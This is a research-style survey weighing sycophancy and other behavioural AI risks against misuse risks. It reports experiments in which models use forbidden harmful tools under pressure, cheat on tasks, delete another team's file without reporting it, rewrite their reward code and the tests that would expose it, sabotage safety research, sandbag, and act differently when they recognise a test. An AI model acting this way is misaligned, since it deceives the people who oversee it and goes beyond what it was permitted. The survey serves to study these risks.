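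The catastrophe could be a terrorist attack with a model's help, which is misuse, or an attack that a misaligned model carries out by itself, which is a behavioural risk. The arithmetic therefore compares rare disasters with common harms, and someone can decide that rare disasters matter more without deciding that misuse matters more than behaviour.

### Can anyone estimate the chance of catastrophe?

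*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that estimates of existential risk from AI are mostly guesses. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are no similar past events from which to estimate the risk of extinction caused by AI.

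Their main evidence is a forecasting tournament from late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong forecasting record, put it at 0.38%. These medians greatly understate the disagreement within and between the groups. An expert at the 75th percentile gave an estimate at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the 25th.

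Track records don't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the probability of rare disasters throughout a career without anyone being able to tell from their scores.

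People who worry about extinction can reply that even the lower median is alarming. A 0.38% chance that eight billion people will die amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, or roughly 400,000 for each year to 2100. That is hundreds of times the hypothetical toll from flattery. The two would be equal only if the superforecasters' median were several hundred times too high. An error that large is possible if the estimates are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, but it is a lot to assume.

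*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probability estimates as one tool to use alongside others, such as scenario planning. A government that spends nothing on preventing a catastrophe is acting as if the risk were negligible, even if it never estimates the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their objection to public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies, which make many of the decisions about what to test.

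### The case for putting capability and misuse first

The simplest argument is severity. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms. In the worked example, deaths from flattery would take almost four years to reach 2,000, and a pathogen could kill that many people much faster.

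Severe harm need not come only from a model's capabilities or from misuse. Shevlane and colleagues count a significant decline in the quality of public discourse as a possible extreme harm, along with the widespread disempowerment of people and governments. A model's habits could contribute to either. Whether they would is an empirical question, but it is easy to overlook if a definition of severe harm counts only deaths and economic damage.

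Severe harms can also be hard to undo. A company can withdraw a flattering model, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, but nobody can recall a virus after its release. One of OpenAI's five criteria for the capabilities it tracks most closely is that the harm must be immediate, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

That reply works for the model but not for harm it has already caused. A user who stopped taking blood-pressure tablets may already have had a stroke. The effects of persuasion are especially hard to undo, because someone who has been talked into a belief may see nothing to correct. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying that it didn't meet the criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. This is reasonable for ordinary propaganda, which people have learnt to live with, but less reassuring for a hypothetical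 model persuasive enough to talk people out of looking for a solution.

The harm must also be "net new", meaning it couldn't have occurred in the same way with the tools available in 2021. Flattery is much older than that, but under OpenAI's criterion a harm can count as new because of its scale or cost. A cheap AI confidant that flatters a billion people at any hour is new in that sense.

Developers can also set clear thresholds for capabilities. OpenAI considers a model's biological capability "High" if it gives meaningful help, beyond what was available in 2021, to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. The company must then have adequate safeguards before releasing the model. Its tests cover five stages of making a biological threat, from the idea to the release of the agent. Deciding what counts as "meaningful" still takes a lot of judgement, but people agree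 that a model is safer if it gives a terrorist less help.

A tester measuring flattery first has to decide how much agreement is appropriate. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment tests to be harder to build than capability tests, because a model has to behave well in many different settings. A model whose test answers indicate that it doesn't mind being shut down might still resist if it had a real opportunity.

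Developers could still set thresholds for behaviour. For example, a developer could decide that a model must not endorse stopping prescribed medication in more than 1 in 10,000 realistic conversations. The number would be partly arbitrary, as many speed limits are. A risk can also be serious even if it is hard to measure.

Capability tests also depend on behaviour, since a model might deliberately do badly on them. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and defines it as both an ability and a propensity. Its framework requires testers to find a way round the problem or to assume a conservative upper limit on what the model can do. If a model were good enough at sandbagging, testers would need to know something about its dispositions before they could trust its capability results. This is a strong reason to give severe behavioural risks high priority, but it hardly applies to milder ones such as everyday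 flattery.

A final worry is that safety work will be spread too thin, because experts have limited time and a company that treats every fault as an emergency may miss real emergencies. Critics of catastrophic warnings worry instead that such warnings distract from present harms. It is unclear how much work on catastrophic risks competes with work on present harms. A psychologist studying dependence on chatbots probably wouldn't otherwise be designing virology tests, but the two kinds of work may well compete for computing power and for the attention of the executives who decide when to release a model.

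### The case for parity: scale

People who want behavioural risks to have equal priority usually start with the number of users affected. A person has to decide to misuse a model, and few people want to kill thousands of others. Behavioural faults affect people who have no bad intentions, which is almost everyone. Far more people ask models for advice about health or relationships than try to use them for terrorism.

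A large number of conversations doesn't prove that the total harm is large. Most flattery is probably harmless, and someone who receives bad advice may ignore it. The same model may also talk people out of dangerous ideas. Its faults would still be worth fixing, but the net harm would be smaller than a count of its failures suggests.

Market pressure can correct flattery if users notice the harm and stop using the product, but *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that users prefer sycophantic models, which gives developers an incentive to keep them that way. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimised for users' well-being, similarly describes sycophancy as a predictable result of training models to win approval. It says the problem begins when a model fails to distinguish comforting people from endorsing their beliefs. A frightened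 user who is losing touch with reality may then take ordinary kindness as confirmation.

Competition can still punish flattery that is crude enough to annoy people. It's much less likely to remove the pleasant kind.

### Gradual harm

The worked example treats each harm as a separate event, but harms may also build on one another. Kasirzadeh contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. The decisive route is through a sudden event, typically a superintelligent AI system taking over the world. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor.

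The paper illustrates the idea with a fictional scenario set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has damaged trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments struggle to coordinate a response because each is dealing with its own crises and failing infrastructure. Disinformation from before the blackouts deepens social divisions and makes order harder to restore.

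This story supports paying attention to smaller harms, but it gives only limited support for giving behavioural risks equal priority. The fakes, the surveillance and the cyberattack are mostly misuse, and the job losses would occur even if every model behaved perfectly. Kasirzadeh also acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications. Including flattery in the story would require explaining what it would weaken and by how much.

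Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower route, which needs neither a hostile AI system nor a final shock. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people's interests at present.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
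3. As AI systems replace people, the need for human participation declines, and people lose influence along with it.
4. AI systems may also be better than people at pursuing whatever a system rewards, including things that are bad for people.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when companies use their wealth to influence governments.
6. Eventually people might lose the power to change course, or even to meet their basic needs.

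A government that taxes its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. It would have less reason to do so if its money came from taxing AI companies instead. Officials might not notice anything wrong, since each step in that change could look like an improvement in efficiency.

Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that AI could still disempower people even if each system did what its designers intended. On that view, testing models for bad behaviour wouldn't solve the problem, so their argument does not fit easily with giving the two kinds of risk equal priority. Shevlane and colleagues left such structural risks out of their plan for a similar reason, since tests of a model reveal little about the society around it.

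The part of *Gradual Disempowerment* about culture has more to do with behaviour. It describes AI companions that offer unlimited patience and affection, and content that becomes increasingly good at exploiting people's weaknesses. Societies take time to develop what the paper calls cultural "antibodies", as they eventually did to some extent with spam, and AI might change too quickly for them to adapt. A model's tendency to flatter or manipulate could speed up these cultural changes, so reducing that tendency would presumably help, even if it didn't address the economic problem.

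Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts portray people as too passive. Jedlička argues that they include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would stop it, such as strikes and political movements. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later attacked threshing machines. More recently, screenwriters have gone on strike over AI. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is not the most likely outcome.

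The criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and argues that society's ability to correct itself declines as the damage accumulates. Kulveit and colleagues also consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that the companies gaining from automation would use their wealth to influence public opinion and policy. Still, neither paper shows that the harmful pressures would be stronger than the resistance. Jedlička's examples don't settle which would be stronger either, since the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect.

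It is also easier to imagine people resisting some harms than others. A worker who loses a job to a machine has an obvious grievance, but someone who enjoys a chatbot's company and gradually stops asking friends for advice may have no complaint.

### Damage to judgement

A related argument is that some behavioural faults make other risks harder to manage. People need reasonably accurate beliefs to notice a danger, agree on what to do and check whether it worked. Suppose an engineer asks a model whether a safety test is good enough, and the model says yes because the engineer is proud of it. The flattery doesn't kill anyone directly, but if the test was meant to detect help with biological weapons, it makes safeguards more likely to fail and so increases the risk of misuse.

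Listing harms separately misses this effect. Counting affected users also misses it, because a few engineers and officials have far more influence over catastrophic risks than most people do. If this argument is right, it might make sense to test for flattery especially carefully in models that help with safety research.

The effect could be small, however. Engineers have colleagues who disagree with them, and good organisations don't let one person approve a safety test. Models may also improve human judgement on balance by finding mistakes people would have missed. The argument is strongest where people use models to replace the checks that would otherwise catch a mistake, for example by asking a second copy of the same model to review the first copy's work.

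### Everyday faults as practice

Studying flattery is a relatively safe way to learn about problems that could later become dangerous. Researchers can create the behaviour in a small model, try to remove it and see whether it comes back. If severe misalignment has similar causes, such as training that rewards the appearance of good work, the lessons might carry over. Kasirzadeh similarly argues that methods can carry over, saying that interpretability research began with social risks such as bias and developed into techniques for studying existential ones.

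More worryingly, mild faults could grow into severe ones. Research on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow fault produces broad bad behaviour, is directly relevant to this possibility.

One objection is that lessons from chatbots may not transfer to agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that alignment training has much the same weakness as tests that use written questionnaires. In a questionnaire, a model might read that its developer is about to replace it and be asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at work would have to piece the same facts together from an email and a folder of instructions, mixed in with a lot of unrelated office chat, and it could actually make the copy. So training a chatbot to stop flattering people might do little to stop an agent from sabotaging code.

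Practice could even backfire. Shevlane and colleagues warn that if developers keep choosing training methods because the resulting models pass the tests, they may gradually select for models that only appear safe. A company that became very good at lowering its sycophancy score could overestimate its ability to control more dangerous behaviour.

The practice still has some value despite both objections. If a developer failed to fix flattery, which is common and easy to provoke, that would be strong evidence that it isn't ready to deal with deliberate deception, though success would be much weaker evidence that it is ready.

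### Equal importance, equal funding and equal power to block a release

"Parity" between two risks can mean that they are expected to do equal harm, that they receive equal funding, or that a bad result on either can block a model's release. People often argue for one of these and are understood to mean another. Kasirzadeh, for example, calls for "equal attention" to how social risks compound into existential ones, which is a claim about research priorities and doesn't imply that a high sycophancy score should stop a release.

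How much money a problem should get depends on how much good the money would do, as well as on how important the problem is. Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, advises people to look for problems that are solvable and neglected as well as big, because an extra person can do the most good there. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a possible catastrophe accounts for 10,000 expected deaths a year and flattery for 520. If another $10 million would reduce the first by 0.1% or the second by 10%, it would save 10 lives if spent on catastrophe and 52 if spent on flattery, so it should go to reducing flattery. If it could instead reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1%, it would save 100 lives there and should go to preventing catastrophe.

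Everyday flattery seems fairly tractable. Developers can measure some forms of it, and xAI reported that written instructions reduced it. It is less clear how neglected the problem is. Companies have a commercial reason to fix flattery that irritates users but little reason to fix flattery that users enjoy, so outside money would probably do more good if spent on the second kind.

Gradual disempowerment is nearly the reverse. Kulveit and colleagues say that most work on existential risk has been motivated by misuse and sudden takeover, which suggests that gradual disempowerment is neglected. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on their careers, considers the problem potentially very important in its guide *Gradual disempowerment*, but is unsure which interventions would be best. It recommends more research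 and lists several reasons someone might give the problem lower priority, including that AI systems which do what people want could help people solve it.

Blocking a release makes most sense when the harm would be irreversible and the test is reliable enough to justify a delay. Help with biological weapons meets the first condition and, with good tests, may meet the second. The same is true of clear evidence that a model hides its conduct from its developers, because monitoring after release might come too late or not work at all.

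Mild flattery usually meets neither. Tests before release may also miss it, since dependence can take weeks of conversation to develop. It would often be better to release a model to a small group first, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary. Shevlane and colleagues recommend gradual release and continued review for much the same reason. But this approach requires a company to be willing to withdraw a model that users like.

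Some everyday faults are serious enough to block a release. If a model regularly encouraged suicidal users to hurt themselves, for example, the company would struggle to defend releasing it on the grounds that it could fix the problem later. The decision to block a release should depend on how bad and how reversible the harm is, so a flat rule that behavioural risks can or can't stop a release would get some cases wrong.

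### What each side needs to show

The argument from scale depends on the empirical claims that flattery measurably harms people and that such harm is common. Testing the first claim requires comparing users with similar people who used a less flattering model or none at all. A laboratory experiment could show harm but would give little evidence of how common it is, while a survey of conversations could show that flattery is widespread without showing that anyone is worse off.

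The argument about practice needs evidence that faults in small models resemble severe ones in more capable models, or respond to the same fixes. The more alarming version needs evidence that small faults grow, for example that a model trained to flatter people becomes more likely to deceive them in other ways. Neither claim follows from evidence that flattery hurts users, and a very harmful fault might never get worse.

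People who worry about gradual harm have to show that disruptions add up faster than institutions can repair them. This is probably the hardest of the claims to test, because the trend might be difficult to reverse by the time it is obvious.

People who would put capability and misuse risks first also rely on empirical claims. One is that a catastrophe is likely enough to outweigh common harms, which in the worked example means a chance of more than about 1 in 1,900 a year. Another is that models help people who want to cause mass deaths do significantly more than they could with a library and a search engine. If they want to leave behavioural faults until after release, they must also assume that companies will notice the faults in time and correct them even when users would rather keep the model as it is.

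## Experiments on models: what they tend to do and whether small faults grow

A tester only has to see a model break into a computer system once to show that it can. A tendency is harder to establish because it is a rate, which depends on the situations the tester samples.

Suppose a model never cheats on programming tasks it can solve and cheats on half of those it can't. If 1% of a company's tasks are beyond it, it will cheat on 0.5% of them. On a benchmark where half the tasks are beyond it, it will cheat on 25%. Both figures describe the same model accurately. In general:

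Rate = Σ (w × p)

Here p is the model's chance of behaving badly in one kind of situation, and w is that situation's share of the sample. Testers choose the shares when they build a benchmark but seldom know the shares in ordinary use.

Good conduct is even harder to demonstrate. If a model misbehaves in none of 25 randomly chosen situations, testers can be 95% confident only that it would misbehave in fewer than about 11% of such situations. Testers also don't choose situations at random. They tend to pick ones that encourage misbehaviour, because otherwise they might wait a very long time to see any.

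### A forbidden tool and a safe one that never works

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate tendency from skill by giving models ready-made dangerous abilities. Each of their 979 scenarios gives an agent a task, a safe tool for completing it, and a harmful tool that offers a shortcut. The instructions name the harmful tool, describe the damage it would do, and forbid its use. Both tools are simulated, so a model that knows no virology can still choose to do something dangerous with a virus. The scenarios cover severe behavioural risks involving cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-proliferation, where a model copies itself or gathers resources without permission.

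The safe tool always returns an error, and the model learns that the fault is in the software behind the tool, so changing the request won't help. The model then receives up to 12 messages, each more insistent than the last and from increasingly senior people. Each scenario has six versions, with a different kind of pressure in each, such as a deadline, a threat to replace the model or a hint that nobody is checking. The score is the share of tests in which the model uses the forbidden tool at any point.

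Across 12 models, the average score was 18.6% before any pressure and 46.9% by the end. A model's score without pressure was a poor predictor of its score under pressure. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 3.6% to 12.2%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 3.7% to 77.8%. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest final score, at 10.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 79.0%.

Changing the forbidden tool's name to something harmless raised the average further, to 64.2%, although the warnings about its effects stayed the same. o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Some of these models' restraint apparently depended on the tool having an alarming name. They were also more careful in some fields than others. With the original names, o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 4.3% of the biological scenarios and 31.3% of the cybersecurity ones. Developers may have put more effort into training models to avoid biological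 weapons, though Sehwag and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

Capability hardly predicted any of this. The correlation between a model's score and its rating on LMArena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, was about 0.10. The paper is inconsistent about the direction, describing more capable models as slightly worse in one place and slightly safer in another. The inconsistency matters little, because with only 12 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The result is good evidence that nobody could have ranked these 12 models' tendencies from their abilities, but weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general.

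A more serious weakness is that the figure without pressure covers one round of up to 12 turns, whereas the final figure covers up to 13 rounds, so part of the increase could come from giving the model more chances. Sehwag and colleagues found that models often used the forbidden tool immediately after a pressure message, in more than 90% of cases for GPT-4o, which suggests that the messages had some effect. A version with the same number of neutral messages would separate the effect of pressure from that of repetition. The percentages also describe jobs that, unlike most, an agent can't finish safely.

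### How often current models cheat

Cheating on ordinary tasks is a milder fault. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat, in December 2026. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report it.

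InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
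| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates among Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so advanced models do not inevitably cheat often. Training, or some other choice the developer makes, must explain much of the difference. The small differences near the top mean less, since 25 scenarios are a small sample of the situations an agent might meet.

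Other tests give quite different figures. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of text. It counts as cheating any shortcut that is outside the task's scope or explicitly against the rules (The Next Web, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). It ran each of five models 475 times, and the cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*).

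Instructions also greatly affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Telling models not to cheat, listing the forbidden methods and warning that cheating meant failure reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under stricter instructions, and much of the remaining cheating moved from looking up answers online to probing the computers that ran the test. An earlier audit by the US standards agency, NIST, found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from a similar benchmark. A single cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which models, tasks and instructions it covers.

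Cheating also distorts capability tests. With ordinary instructions, the models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The pass rate therefore reflects both hacking skill and cheating.

### Do these tests measure the right thing?

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. A questionnaire about extraversion has it if people who score highly behave in more extraverted ways. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the written questionnaires common in AI safety testing lack evidence of construct validity. One of them asks a model playing a babysitter to choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe, and testers learn very little from a right answer.

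A tester who draws conclusions about agents from a questionnaire makes two assumptions. The first is that the model's answers match what it does once surrounding software gives it tools, memory and a stream of real information. The second is that its conduct in the sampled situations carries over to all the others that matter. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first assumption and admit that their evidence against it is preliminary.

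PropensityBench provides some of the missing evidence. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time, so a questionnaire alone would have given all 12 nearly perfect marks. Under pressure, the models then used the tools in 10.5% to 79.0% of tests.

Asking a model about its conduct afterwards isn't reliable either. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and often as allowed. AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules, which would make those cases closer to incompetence than to dishonesty.

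Tests like PropensityBench and Gray Swan's let the agent act, so they don't rely on the first assumption, but this doesn't address the second. PropensityBench's agents get a briefing that points out the one thing they mustn't do, whereas an agent at work may have to find out for itself that deleting a file would hurt somebody.

Comparisons between models sometimes hold even when the exact rates don't, and developers may only need to know which of two models is safer. But a comparison would not have helped with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were indistinguishable until the pressure began.

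Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Kumarage and colleagues ran more than 1,000 written scenarios on 11 open models and found signs of risky conduct in 14% to 73% of them, depending on the model. Newer generations did much better. This could be real progress, or, as they suggest, newer models may be better at recognising an evaluation and adapting to it. They tried to prevent this by banning words such as "test" from the scenarios and by making the problems hard enough that a model had to reason through them, but neither measure guarantees that the models didn't recognise the evaluation.

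Test results aren't a safe minimum estimate of a model's bad behaviour, even if models tend to behave better when they notice a test. A model that misreads a test's purpose can look worse than it would in ordinary use, as well as better. When Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deliberate underperformance, the model tried to work out what the test was for. According to the news site Forkast, it guessed entirely wrong in about 70% of these samples and adopted strategies that didn't suit the real purpose.

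Anthropic acknowledges that it is still difficult to reliably find the most concerning behaviour before release. A low rate of concerning behaviour in a realistic test is therefore only modest reassurance, though a high rate is a good reason to investigate a model.

### From flattery to tampering

Much of the interest in everyday cheating comes from the suspicion that a model which cheats when little is at stake is likely to cause worse trouble when the stakes are higher, a view reported in Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The claim also matters to people who want behavioural risks to have the same priority as misuse. Finding that some models both cheat and deceive wouldn't prove it, because careless training could cause both. A better method is to train a model to cheat on low-stakes tasks and check whether more serious faults appear.

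In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether small faults grow into more serious ones. They trained a model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious faults. In an early one, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then put the model in an environment it hadn't trained on, where it had access to the code that calculated its reward.

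The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730. In seven of those trials it also changed the tests that would have revealed the rewrite. The comparison model, which had ordinary helpfulness training but was not trained on the series of environments, never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. Although the rate is tiny, the difference between the models is far too large to be due to chance.

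The researchers also retrained the model to stop flattering people and misusing the checklist. Tampering became rarer but didn't disappear, which suggests that fixing visible faults won't always fix hidden ones.

The study is fairly weak evidence that flattery itself grows into something worse. Altering a checklist to hide unfinished work came between the flattery and the final test, and it is already close to tampering with a reward. The researchers also built every environment to reward misconduct and ordered the environments by how serious the misconduct was. Real training contains loopholes too, but they aren't deliberately arranged in that order.

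### Narrow training with broad effects

Later experiments, which started from different faults, found much higher rates of transfer. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, later published in *Nature*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. None of the examples concerned ethics or the future of humanity. The researchers then asked the model open questions on unrelated subjects. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, with some expressing hostility to people and others giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

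The effect appeared unusually often on the eight questions. On a broader set that the researchers chose in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is still a surprising result of training on bad code.

One control model, trained on secure code, showed no such effect, so fine-tuning on code alone wasn't the cause. Another was trained on the same insecure code, but with the user explaining that it was for a computer security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned either. Since the code was identical, the difference must come from what supplying it implied about the assistant. Secretly adding a flaw to a customer's program betrays the customer, which isn't true of giving a student an example they asked for.

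The researchers also compared the model trained on insecure code with a jailbroken model, one trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model complied with such requests less often but gave more misaligned answers to innocent questions. Emergent misalignment therefore isn't simply a loss of the ability to refuse, and a test of misuse safeguards could miss it.

In another variant, the insecure code appeared only when the user's message contained a particular phrase. The resulting model seemed misaligned only when the phrase was present. A developer who didn't know the phrase could test such a model for a long time without detecting the misalignment.

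Most of the misaligned conduct in the study was text the model wrote in a chat, so the objection about questionnaires applies here too. A model that writes that it wants power may not do anything to get it. The effect may also be fairly easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore good conduct, though a developer would have to notice the problem first.

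### Cheating in realistic training

Developers don't normally train their models on secretly insecure code, but they sometimes reward cheating by accident when a program that checks answers has a loophole. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this by giving a pre-trained model hints about how to game its rewards and then training it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

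The model learned to cheat. It also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as considering harmful goals, cooperating with imagined criminals and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. This is much closer to severe behavioural risk than anything in the chat experiments, because the model was acting as an agent on a plausible task.

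After ordinary safety training on chat-style requests, the model behaved well on chat-style tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, so the chat-style results were misleading. This is an example of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's criticism that lessons from alignment training in conversation may not carry over to agentic tasks.

The researchers found three remedies that worked:

- Preventing the cheating, for example by closing the loopholes.
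- Using a wider variety of requests in safety training.
- Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting.

In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that cheating is allowed. The model still cheated in training, but its wider misalignment fell by roughly 75% to 90%. Strict instructions not to cheat increased that misalignment when training still rewarded cheating. The effect of giving permission resembles Betley's result with the security class. If the developer permits a trick, a model can learn it without learning that it is the sort of assistant that breaks rules.

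It also complicates Kouremetis's finding that strict instructions reduce cheating. Such instructions probably do help once a model has been trained, but during training they can make matters worse unless the developer also stops rewarding violations.

The study's main limitation is that the model started with hints about how to cheat. The researchers didn't have to wait for it to discover the tricks, but the study doesn't show how often the whole process would occur without help. Later research makes the concern harder to dismiss. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat in training also went on to more serious misconduct.

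### Directions for traits

One explanation for these results is that models represent broad traits of character internally, and that training on a narrow fault moves one of these traits. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona vectors*, looked for such representations in two small open models. While a model works, its internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers. The researchers collected activity from answers that displayed a trait and answers that didn't, and subtracted one average from the other:

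v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

In this formula, h⁺ is the activity when the trait is present, h⁻ the activity when it is absent, and v the direction of the trait. They computed v for sycophancy, making up facts and a trait they called evil. Adding v to the model's activity made the model display the trait, which is evidence that the direction influences behaviour and doesn't merely correlate with it.

They then trained the models on flawed data, such as incorrect mathematics or bad medical advice. The more this training shifted a model along a trait's direction, the more of the trait it showed afterwards, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. Some data with only one obvious fault increased several traits. For example, incorrect mathematics could make a model more sycophantic and more malicious.

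Developers can use this to check whether a set of training data is likely to push a model in a bad direction before they use it. But the result doesn't show that one trait leads to another over time. Movement along one trait's direction also correlated with other traits (0.34 to 0.86), so the directions overlap, which could simply mean that bad data degrades many things at once.

### Warmth and agreeableness

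Everyday traits, including ones developers want, can be linked in the same way. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained five models on answers that another model had rewritten in a warmer style. They instructed the rewriting model to be empathetic and reassuring and to sound like a trusted friend, while keeping every fact the same and adding little length.

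The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. They were more likely to support conspiracy theories, get facts wrong and give poor medical advice, and more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. As a control, the researchers used the same method to train models to be cold. Those did about as well as the originals, so retraining on a new style wasn't enough to cause the extra errors.

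The result is more worrying for companion chatbots than for laboratories afraid of sabotage, because it shows that training a model to have a commercially attractive manner can also give it an everyday fault. One possible reason is that the rewriting instructions also required the writer to acknowledge and validate the user's feelings. The training examples may have taught the models to do this without teaching them when to stop.

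Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, varied the persona a model played without changing its training. They wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had each of 13 small open models rate how agreeable each persona was. Each persona then faced 4,950 messages in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B.

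That correlation seems less alarming given the actual rates. Llama agreed 36% of the time without a persona, but an average of 5% of the time with one. In all nine models that showed the correlation, the average persona was less sycophantic than no persona. An agreeable persona may therefore be worse than a disagreeable one but still better than none. In the largest model tested, which has 20 billion parameters, the correlation was reversed.

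The experiment is partly circular, because a character described as accommodating should accommodate people. The scoring also used keywords to detect agreement with opinions, so it couldn't distinguish flattery from agreement with a sensible view. The study is useful evidence that a developer's choice of character affects sycophancy, but it has little to do with whether sycophancy grows into something else.

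### Is sycophancy one tendency?

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) propose in *Gotta Catch them all* that a sycophantic model can agree for at least three reasons: to keep relations warm, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Their proposal challenges the assumption, made when people talk of sycophancy growing, that it is one thing. They gave instructions matching each motive to Google's open model Gemma-2 and put it in 948 situations with social pressure.

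The outputs were hard to tell apart. A classifier that saw only the text identified the motive 57.8% of the time. The model's internal activity was a different matter, since a simple classifier reading it could separate the three perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards. (A model processes text in a sequence of layers.)

The classifier might only have been detecting which instructions the model had received, so Jain and colleagues repeated the test without any instructions about character. They used situations that would provoke each motive, and the classifier still scored 96.7%. This is better evidence, although the classifier may partly be recognising the type of situation rather than the model's reason for agreeing.

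The three motives also share a dominant direction, and the differences between them are smaller variations around it. Removing the directions specific to one motive changed the model's behaviour by less than 7%, so an engineer can't simply turn a motive off this way. The three are probably better described as related tendencies with a common core than as separate tendencies.

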